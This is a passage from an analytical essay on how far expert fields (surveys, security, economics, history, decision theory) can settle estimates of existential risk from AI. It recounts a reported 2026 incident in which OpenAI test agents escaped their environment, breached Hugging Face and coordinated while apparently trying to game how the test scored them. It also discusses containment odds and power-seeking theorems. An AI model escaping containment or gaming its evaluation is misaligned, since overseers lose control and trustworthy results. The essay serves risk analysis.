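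That would be good advice if learning the concepts made people concerned, but the concern may come first, because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. People who know the most ghost-hunting terms are probably more afraid of ghosts than average, but that is no reason to defer to them. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, at most about ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship where Field did the research.

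His results are more useful for showing where the two groups disagree. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, and academics averaged 3.35. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. On whether warnings of catastrophe are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. The sample included so few safety researchers that the exact figures mean little, but the two groups seem to be much closer on what training produces than on whether people could deal with it, which machine learning expertise does not especially qualify someone to answer.

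Researchers agree most about what to do. In the 2016 survey, 47% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The figure was 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in the 2024 round 72% wanted more safety research. But someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want more research, so this agreement is weak evidence about the probability.

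### When researchers answer the whole question

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when the mean was about 18%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ranged from 0 to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

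AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the median hardly changed between four wordings in 2023. It was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. That is much steadier than the dates for automation, which suggests that the figure isn't an accident of phrasing. It could still be conventional, though. If people choose a number of years because it sounds reasonable, they might also choose 5% because it sounds like a small risk that a sensible person takes seriously.

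People at the leading companies disagree as well. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are hard to compare because they differ in timeframe and conditions.

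A follower of piecewise deference should give all these numbers little weight, because a machine learning researcher can't produce one without guessing about security, biology and politics.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction aren't scientific unless someone could prove them wrong. Parts of them can be tested. In one common story, an AI system designs a lethal virus and tricks a person into making it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that this would work, because the parts of an organism have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature. If it were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too. Machine learning researchers can measure how good a system's designs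 look on paper, but most lack Xing's training in microbiology, and they can't say whether a laboratory could turn a design into a working virus.

### How security specialists judge a barrier

Machine learning researchers usually report an average. If a program labels 99.9% of test pictures correctly, that is an excellent result, and the other 0.1% barely affects it. A security specialist assumes that somebody is looking for the 0.1%, and that the defence fails if this opponent succeeds once. The opponent chooses the input, can try again after failing, and, by an old rule of cryptography, is assumed to know everything about the system except the secret key.

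If an attacker makes n independent attempts and each works with probability p, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.001 of succeeding, a single attempt almost certainly fails. But a thousand attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and five thousand do so 99% of the time. To keep the risk over a thousand attempts to 1%, the defender needs p to be about one in 100,000. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. Repeating a failed trick adds little to the attacker's chances, while an attacker who learns from each failure does better than these figures predict.

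A capability score from machine learning can mislead someone who cares about containment. By METR's 80% standard, a system that got through a barrier on 5% of its attempts would count as unable to do the task, but over 50 independent attempts it would have a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

Defenders respond by adding layers. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if one administrator's password opens all three, they fail together at least one time in a hundred. Security specialists are good at finding shared weaknesses like that password, which an outsider who just multiplied the three failure rates would miss.

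Whether a given barrier will hold is also almost entirely a question for these two fields. Their researchers seldom disagree for long about whether a particular attack works, since others can repeat it. One successful break-in proves that a barrier can fail, but many failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it will hold. If a system tries to escape 300 times and never succeeds, its true chance per attempt could still be about 1%, because a system with that chance would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. Those attempts also come from this year's system. Next year's may be much better at finding flaws, perhaps better than the people testing the barrier, in which case the testers' own failure to break out would be weak evidence that the system can't.

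A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model, and the developer can't take it back. Computer security specialists can say which defences would stop a lone criminal and which would stop a government willing to bribe an employee. People who study intelligence services are better placed to judge which of these will try to steal a model, and how much a company will spend to stop them depends partly on competition.

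### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, says the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says the company didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

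The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An estimate of containment that considered each agent separately would have been badly wrong, because once one agent found something useful, the others could use it too.

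For an outsider, this is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its systems and not notice for days. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, so OpenAI wasn't uniquely careless. The incident is weaker evidence about whether containment is possible, because a test environment that engineers build for convenience may be much easier to leave than the best one they could build. Security specialists can estimate how well the best barrier would hold, but they can't find out by attacking a copy of the network whether a company under pressure would build that barrier, maintain it and put up with the delays.

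The breach also shows why the answer from security has to be conditional. Leaving accidents aside,

P(escape) = P(the system tries) × P(it succeeds given that it tries)

Security specialists deliberately set the first factor, the chance that the system tries to escape, to 100%, because a defence that works only against a well-behaved system is of little use. That assumption is sensible when designing a barrier, but not when estimating a risk. If an attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance of escape could be 0.9% or 90%, depending on whether the chance of trying is 1% or 100%. To estimate the chance of trying, the outsider has to return to the machine learning researchers, who are divided about what goals training produces.

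In July the agents did try. The investigators studied the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test awarded marks, which is much closer to cheating in an exam than to seizing power. A security specialist who had found the same hole beforehand could have warned OpenAI that the agents could reach other companies' computers, but could not have predicted whether they would do so to get marks, to steal money or not at all.

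## What economics, the history of technology and decision theory can answer

Money, habit and competition partly determine whether anyone builds a dangerous AI system, and how carefully. Machine learning researchers and security specialists have no special training in these subjects, so outsiders usually turn to economists and historians of technology. Two other questions seem to fall to decision theorists, who study how a rational agent would choose: whether a very capable machine would seek power, and what people should do about a danger when they can't agree on its probability.

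### How much AI could raise growth

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. One of the lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated the gain in productivity roughly as

gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

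He judged that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, measured by their value, and that within ten years firms would find it worth using for 23% of those. If AI cuts the cost of these tasks by 14.4%, productivity rises by about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. His figures for total output are a little higher because firms would also invest more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the midpoint of his output figures, 1.25% over ten years, or about 0.12% a year.

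The same paper compares this with a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The paper also includes a scenario of 18% annual growth, in which machines can replace workers perfectly and wages collapse.

The assumption that separates the low estimates from the high ones is whether AI can replace human labour in every task, including research. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each step uses a tenth of the workers' time, and the firm can't skip any of them. If AI did nine of the steps instantly and for nothing, all the workers could move to the tenth, and output would rise tenfold and then stop. In general,

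highest possible output ÷ present output = 1 ÷ (share of the work that still needs people)

If AI did 99% of the work, output could rise up to a hundredfold. That limit would disappear only if AI did all of it.

At that point machines can make more machines, and output depends only on how many there are. If a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollars of output a year, their owners reinvest a fraction s of it, and a fraction d of the machines wears out, then

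growth rate = s × a − d

With a at 0.5, s at 0.6 and d at 0.05, the economy grows by 25% a year without any new ideas. Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a model of this kind in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect growth to approach the growth rate of the stock of computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30% a year, and say that fully automating either production or research would be enough for this. They assume that energy and other inputs keep up, which many economists would dispute because power stations take years to build.

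Acemoglu and the explosive-growth modellers could both be right, because he estimates AI's economic impact if it affects few tasks, while they estimate its impact if it can perform all of them. Economists can say what follows in each case, but to find out which case applies, an outsider has to go back to machine learning researchers, whose forecasts of full automation shift by decades depending on how the question is worded.

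### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate economists' views about AI progress from their views about its effects. They asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, to forecast the American economy. Respondents gave an overall forecast, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers followed up with respondents who contradicted themselves, so it was much less likely to collect opinions made up on the spot. Well-known economists mostly declined, and only two took part.

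In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under this scenario was 3.5% a year, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

| Forecast or model | What AI can do | Growth per year | Years for the economy to double |
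|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' overall forecast for 2045–49 | Whatever they expect | 2.5% | 28 |
| Economists, if progress is rapid | Most tasks better than people | 3.5% | 20 |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | Most tasks better than people | 5.3% | 13 |
| Perfect-replacement scenario | Every task | 18% | 4 |
| Growiec and Prettner | Every task | 20–30% | 3–4 |

Some economists have considered the explosive-growth models and rejected them, but the survey doesn't show that economists in general have. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey under the same title, mentions economists who doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. But the survey's scenario covers "most" tasks, while the models require "all", and Karger and colleagues told respondents that it described what AI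 could do, leaving open how much of it people would adopt. An economist who fully accepted the models could therefore still answer 3.5%, on the grounds that people would remain the bottleneck. Englander worried about this kind of mix-up, and it persists even in a survey as careful as this one.

According to Karger and colleagues, experts disagree about the economy of 2050 mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If so, even a perfect forecast of AI progress from machine learning researchers would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved.

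The forecasts of AI progress may already be out of date. In the slow scenario, which economists gave a 39% chance, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. About three months after the survey closed, METR estimated that Mythos had at least a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 16 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than a real client's, and the scenario also covers robots and other areas, so this estimate doesn't rule the scenario out. But it suggests that progress in programming, at least, was ahead of what many of the economists had in mind.

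These growth rates don't measure the probability of catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In that scenario, correct growth forecasts for every year before the catastrophe would give no warning of it. Some of the economists in the survey also lowered their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario because AI might cause an existential catastrophe, so using those forecasts to estimate the risk would be partly circular.

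### What developers gain by taking risks

Economists have a firmer answer about incentives. A company takes more risk than is good for everyone when it keeps the profit and other people bear most of the loss. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $10 billion by skipping a year of safety tests, but doing so adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $20 billion, so the tests are worth doing. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion, and it gains by skipping them. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no court would be left to award damages.

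Competition makes this worse. Growiec and Prettner argue that firms will hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and that a firm that kept people in charge might lose out to rivals that didn't. They also think explosive growth requires handing over these decisions, since human managers would otherwise be the last bottleneck. If they are right, growth and danger are closely linked, and a government that wanted the full 30% annual growth would have to let machines make the decisions.

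This reasoning predicts the direction of the pressure better than it predicts what any particular company will do. An executive might be more cautious because she cares about her grandchildren, fears prison, or expects customers to leave after an accident. But Growiec and Prettner worry that the few people who decide whether to deploy such a system may be much more willing to take risks than the average person.

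### How much risk would be worth taking

Some readers might expect a paper called *The Economics of p(doom)* to estimate the probability of doom. Growiec and Prettner don't try. They write it as

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

where p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it takes over important decisions if it does, p3 that its goals then conflict with human flourishing, and p4 that an AI with good goals at first can't be corrected when they later turn out to be wrong. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19%. Setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 20%, although transformative AI is certain to arrive in the second case and only as likely as not in the first.

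Growiec and Prettner, the economists who wrote down the formula, have to get its four probabilities from somebody else. As far as they know, nobody has ever asked experts for these estimates, though reviewers have estimated probabilities for a similar list of premises by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Growiec and Prettner therefore chose illustrative values that make the totals match what well-known people have said.

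What they do calculate is how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth, and whether such a planner would pay to reduce the risk. In one version, AI either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or delivers growth of 30% a year for ever. Without it, growth continues at 1.75%. The planner compares

welfare without AI and (1 − p) × welfare with AI

and the largest acceptable p makes the two equal.

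The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling. The middle column below gives results from the paper for a planner who discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

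| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of extinction | The same, if people now consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

(The paper's text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its own table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and the formulas agree with the table.)

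Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, and conclude that the world should spend far more on AI safety. They may well be right, but the very small acceptable risks come partly from an assumption about how well off people already are. The formulas give the results in the middle column if present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, the level at which life has no value. That figure looks like dollars per person per year, which would put subsistence at a dollar a year. With risk aversion at 1.5, people who consume that much already enjoy 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so they have almost nothing to gain from a gamble. The right-hand column uses the same formulas with consumption at 100 times subsistence. People then enjoy only 90% of the maximum, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 6%.

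Many estimates from AI researchers are higher than even 6%, so the case for spending on safety doesn't depend on the smaller figure. But the acceptable risk ranges from 0.001% to 64% across the lower three rows, and no evidence about AI would help anyone choose between them. The choice depends on how much people value becoming very rich compared with staying alive, which is as much an ethical question as an economic one.

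### Whether economic training misleads

Some people think economists are worse than a thoughtful amateur at reasoning about future AI. Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that training in economics gives people habits that work well for ordinary technology but badly for AGI. He uses AGI to mean machines that can do what ambitious adults do, such as starting companies, doing research and picking up new skills.

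He begins with the words "labour" and "capital". Economists learn to think of capital as equipment that makes workers more productive. A machine that can found a company is capital by that definition, but it behaves much more like a worker, and economists who classify it as equipment may never ask what its goals are.

Byrnes also thinks economists are wrong to expect the market for AGI to settle down. When more workers arrive in a country, the value of work doesn't permanently collapse, because there is always more worth doing. When factories make more of a product, they learn to make it more cheaply. AGI is both a worker and a product, so both rules apply to it. As firms make more of it, its work keeps its value while its cost falls, so they have a reason to make still more, and he sees no price at which they would stop.

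His other two complaints are that GDP is a poor measure of how much a technology changes the world, and that economics courses teach people to think about trade and forget about conquest. The last point matters most for existential risk. A standard result in economics shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Trade is therefore better than isolation, but the stronger party may gain even more by killing the weaker one and taking its land. Economists usually assume that the law prevents this, which is reasonable when they study Portugal and England. An outsider also wants to know whether any law would restrain a machine much more capable than the police.

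Two people who replied to the post identified themselves as economists, and both agreed with Byrnes. One, a professor, had already proposed dividing the economy into hardware and software, each of which can be human or machine, instead of labour and capital. Growiec and Prettner use the same division. The replies show that economics can describe the situation Byrnes has in mind, although economists who read a website about AI risk are hardly typical.

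Another commenter defended economists, pointing out that they study growing economies all the time, and that a market can balance today at one price and tomorrow at another. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the feedback that Byrnes describes. The commenter thought that economists reason well but don't expect AI to become as capable as Byrnes does. Byrnes replied that he was complaining about economists who had never considered the possibility of AGI, not those who think it is far away.

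Karger and colleagues asked everyone in their survey to suppose that AI had become very capable, which provides some evidence about this dispute. If economists differed from other people only in what they expected of AI, the two groups' growth forecasts should then have matched. Instead, the economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5%, compared with 4.5% for the general public. That fits Byrnes's theory, but the effect is small. The public's median was also far below 20%, though hardly anyone in that sample can have had years of economics training to unlearn.

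It is sensible for an outsider to defer to economists about what follows from an assumption, while checking whether the assumption is the one that matters. Byrnes criticizes Acemoglu on the second point, arguing that he takes for granted that the next ten years will bring no fundamentally new AI techniques. Acemoglu's 0.66% productivity estimate may still be correct for the AI he describes.

### How fast inventions spread

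The economists in the survey mostly expected modest growth because electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to make the economy noticeably more productive.

Electricity is the favourite example, largely because of *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1900, and about half only around 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor,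 and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and few owners wanted to pull down a factory that still made money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They separate the invention of a method from the development of useful products, and both from the much slower process in which people and organisations, such as hospitals, change how they work. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also think people can keep control of capable systems with fairly ordinary methods, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may access.

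Chatbots are easier to start using than electric motors were. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) notes that language models now have roughly 800 million to a billion weekly users, and that nobody had to reconfigure a factory first. This shows that people can start using AI quickly, but not that they have reorganised their work around it, which was the slow part for electricity. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten her letters is much like the factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the belts.

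AI could also differ by doing the reorganising itself. Factories needed engineers to redesign them, and the supply of engineers was limited. If AI could do the engineers' work too, one cause of the delay would shrink, though customers, regulators and builders would still need time. So whether this history is relevant again depends on whether AI will be able to do every task.

Slow adoption also protects people less from catastrophe than from job loss. Few people lose their jobs to a system until many firms have bought it, but in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test before any customer was involved. Even if historians are right about electric motors, their findings don't show whether the first very capable system will stay contained.

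### How often progress jumps

People who worry about AI often fear that it will improve suddenly, leaving no time to react. AI Impacts looked for sudden improvements in the history of other technologies. For each measure, such as the size of ships or the speed of messages across the Atlantic, its researchers estimated the past rate of progress and then calculated how many years of progress at that rate had arrived at once. If the record length for ships had been rising by a metre a year, a ship 100 metres longer than the previous record would count as a jump of 100 years.

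"Discontinuous progress in history: an update" identifies ten events that clearly produced a jump worth more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example, because a kilogram of explosive suddenly released thousands of times more energy than before. Large jumps have happened, so a sudden advance in AI can't be ruled out on the grounds that technology always improves gradually.

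It is harder to say how often these jumps happen. AI Impacts chose its measures partly by asking people where they thought jumps had occurred, so its collection should contain more of them than a random sample would. A jump on one measure may also have little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern*, for example, a steamship launched in 1858, was far larger than any ship before it but lost its owners a great deal of money.

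### Choosing what to compare AI with

Historians can describe electrification in great detail, but someone still has to judge whether AI resembles it. Other possible analogies include the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the arrival of a new species. Byrnes prefers the last because he thinks AGIs would outnumber people and be more intelligent. He points out that a few thousand early humans eventually became eight billion.

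A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on this choice. If a kind of event has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the probability that it will happen in the next case at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The counts below are rough, and the first two are made up for illustration.

| What AI is compared with | Cases | Catastrophes for those already there | Probability for the next case |
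|---|---|---|---|
| Important inventions | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Inventions as widely useful as electricity | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Other human species when ours spread | 4 | 4 | 83% |

None of these numbers is very reliable. The 5% is higher than the 0.1% because the list is shorter, not because of any danger from electricity. Nobody knows to what extent our ancestors caused the disappearance of the other human species. The record also can't include an invention that killed everyone, since nobody would have been left to write it down. But any of the three comparisons is defensible, and their probabilities differ by a factor of about 800.

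Narayanan and Kapoor raised this problem themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They might answer that they use electricity to explain a process, not to calculate a probability. That is a fair defence, and explaining processes may be the best use of history in general. A historian who knows why factories changed slowly can help someone ask whether the same causes apply to AI. But she has no special knowledge of whether AI is more like a motor or a species, because that depends on what AI systems will be able to do and what goals they will have.

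### Whether capable agents seek power

The prediction of instrumental convergence rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Decision theorists can examine this idea without knowing how anyone will build an AI system, as long as the system has goals and pursues them competently.

The best-known mathematical version is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues. The basic idea works in a very small example. A machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Suppose the machine's preferences among the four outcomes are random. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 3 in 4 chance that it will prefer to stay on. If staying on leads to a choice of n outcomes,

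P(the machine prefers to stay on) = n ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 outcomes, the chance is 99%. Most of the goals the machine could have require it to survive, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Any set of values that a machine places on outcomes can be shuffled among those outcomes in different ways. If one choice leaves open a copy of everything that another leaves open, plus more, then the first is at least as good under at least half of all possible shuffles. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of possible states, and that the machine has a correct model of the world and always finds the best plan. The strongest results also assume that the machine values the distant future almost as much as the present.

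No real system meets those conditions exactly, though a very capable one might come close. The shuffling is a bigger problem, because the theorem counts possible goals and developers don't choose a goal at random. They train a system on particular tasks, and the resulting goals could lead it to seek power much more or much less often than random ones would. The 3 in 4 figure also depends on treating "off" as a single outcome. If the machine cared about what people did after it was shut off, being off would include many outcomes too, and the advantage of staying on could disappear.

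Three philosophers have examined how much this kind of argument establishes. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also supposes that a machine's desires are random. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later. He finds no general tendency towards the other behaviours usually listed, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

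David Thorstad is more critical in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. He thinks the leading theorems fall well short of what the argument for existential risk requires. Even if power would be useful to a machine, the machine might not pursue it so far that people permanently lost control, just as most people would find an extra million dollars useful but very few rob a bank to get it.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts that the claim predicts much in general, because people often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until they know what the agent wants. Fifty million dollars and a seat in parliament are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on whether someone wants to build a telescope or change a law. The claim predicts more about an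 agent with a good chance of getting nearly complete power, since that would serve almost any goal. People worried about existential risk have this case in mind.

The field gives a fairly consistent answer about the direction of the effect but hardly any about its size. A tendency to seek power could raise a system's chance of trying to escape by very different amounts, such as from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 99%. The theorems are compatible with either, so they don't give an outsider the estimate of that chance they need.

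A claim can also become stronger when one field cites another. Growiec and Prettner cite Turner's and Tarsney's work when they write that any open-ended goal implies that a transformative AI will preserve itself and acquire resources, but Tarsney's own conclusion is much more cautious. A reader who trusted economists on growth and also accepted their account of power-seeking would get a more alarming version than the decision theorists give.

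### What to do when the probability is unknown

Decision theory is more helpful about how to act. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was formerly academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he came to the subject already taking such risks seriously. But the rule also applies outside AI. Hospitals admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is a much worse mistake.

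He applies it to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. Price objects that the two sides have different burdens of proof. Someone who says the danger deserves attention needs to show only that it isn't negligible, while someone who dismisses it needs to be extremely sure, and should allow for the chance of being wrong. He compares this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

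Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Airlines make roughly 36 million flights a year, so they can meet this standard and still have several serious accidents annually. That is tolerable because each accident involves one aircraft. If everyone in the world were on the same plane, most people would want a risk lower than one in ten million per flight. They would also want to know how many flights it would make, because the total risk grows with each one.

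Price's first piece of advice about new risks is to listen to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". His rule helps even when nobody can, because it reduces how much an outsider has to know. Suppose a precaution costs a certain amount and removes some fraction of the risk. It is worth taking, on a simple calculation of expected costs and benefits, if the probability of catastrophe is above

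cost ÷ (value of what would be lost × fraction of the risk removed)

If we count only people alive today and value each life at a modest $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. A $10 billion research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above one in 80,000. Even Englander's lowest estimate, one in 20,000, is above that threshold. Someone with his wide range of estimates could therefore support the programme without narrowing the range.

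The fraction of the risk removed matters as much as the probability. If the programme would remove only a millionth of the risk, the threshold would be above 100%, so on these figures no probability of catastrophe would justify it. Even when a small probability is enough to take a danger seriously, there may be no useful precaution against it. Whether a research programme would make AI safer is a question for machine learning and security, and the people best able to answer it are often the ones applying for the funding.

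More drastic measures are harder to judge. Suppose a long halt to AI development would cost $20 trillion and remove half of the risk. The threshold is then 0.5%, which lies inside Englander's range, so the halt would be worth far more than its cost at the top of the range and far less at the bottom. Some decision theorists would tell him to act on a single best guess. Others would let him give extra weight to the worst case, since he has no good grounds for any particular guess. A halt could also delay medicines that would save lives, so Price's rule also bears on the case against it.

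## How far answers to the parts fix the answer to the whole

Suppose every sub-question belonged to a field, and experts in each field gave a single probability as their answer. An outsider would still have to combine those probabilities into one. According to step four of the argument, the separate probabilities determine the overall probability or at least narrow its range. We can test this claim mathematically, without any evidence about AI.

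### The Fréchet bounds

The parts of a risk can combine in two simple ways. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe happens only if every condition on a list is met, just as a burglar needs both a way in and an empty house. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, just as either a river or a burst pipe can flood a cellar. Most real risks mix the two.

In 1935 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived what separate probabilities imply when nobody knows how the parts are related. If a catastrophe needs all n conditions, with probabilities p1 to pn, then

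max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ the smallest of the n probabilities

If any one of them is enough, then

the largest of the n probabilities ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ min(1, p1 + … + pn)

To see where the first pair of limits comes from, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and catastrophe happens exactly when all five conditions hold. Each condition has an 80% chance of holding, so it fails in 200 futures. If all five fail in the same 200, catastrophe happens in the other 800. If each fails in a different 200, one condition fails in every future and catastrophe never happens. The overall probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 80%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 33%, which is correct only if the conditions are independent.

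If each of the five conditions has a 95% probability, each fails in 50 of 1,000 possible futures. These failures prevent the catastrophe in at most 250 futures, even if no two conditions ever fail together, so the probability of catastrophe is at least 75%.

| Chances of the five parts | What catastrophe needs | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | Every part | 0 | 33% | 80% |
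| All 95% | Every part | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Four at 80%, one at 1% | Every part | 0 | 0.4% | 1% |
| All 10% | Any one part | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| Four at 10%, one at 90% | Any one part | 90% | 93% | 100% |

If specialists in five fields each answered "80%", an outsider would learn less than they might expect. Englander's range ran from one in 20,000 to about 90%, and these answers would only lower the top of it to 80%.

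### When one answer goes a long way

Separate answers narrow the range for the whole most when a necessary part is very unlikely or a sufficient part is very likely. In the third row of the table, the 1% answer means the whole can be at most 1% likely, whatever the other four fields answer and however the parts are related. Someone who could get that answer from a reliable field could ignore most of the debate about AI risk.

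No field offers a low limit on the risk over a long period. If catastrophe required machines that can do all human work, the pooled survey estimate of a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 would limit the risk before then to 20%. By 2103 the limit would be 80%. The 14% chance that economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 doesn't set a tighter limit for the next few years, because their scenario included machines that surpass people at most physical tasks, and a system could do enormous damage over the internet without physical skills.

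Sceptics often have a strong answer to one story about how AI might kill everyone. How much that answer lowers the total risk depends on whether catastrophe could also happen in other ways. Eric Xing, for example, doubts that an AI system could trick somebody into assembling a lethal virus. His doubts would be close to decisive if every catastrophe needed such a virus, but if the virus is one of several routes, refuting it doesn't make the others less likely.

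Nobody has shown that something sufficient for catastrophe is very likely. Security specialists have proof that particular barriers fail, but an AI system's escape leads to catastrophe only if the system also aims to do harm and is able to do it.

An outsider can avoid the bounds altogether by asking for conditional probabilities. For any list of conditions,

P(all of them) = P(first) × P(second given first) × P(third given first and second) × …

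and this is exact whether or not the conditions are related. If the first has an 80% chance, and each of the next four has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the whole has a 65% chance. Each condition could still have an 80% chance taken by itself. Growiec and Prettner define their four probabilities in this way, and Joe Carlsmith does the same in his chain of premises.

The drawback is that the later questions are harder to assign to a single field. A security specialist may know how often companies fail to keep out intruders, but she would find it much harder to estimate how often they would fail to contain an AI system, supposing that such systems exist, have goals of their own and already run much of the economy. She would have to know how these earlier suppositions would change her own subject.

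### Five risks rated by separate experts

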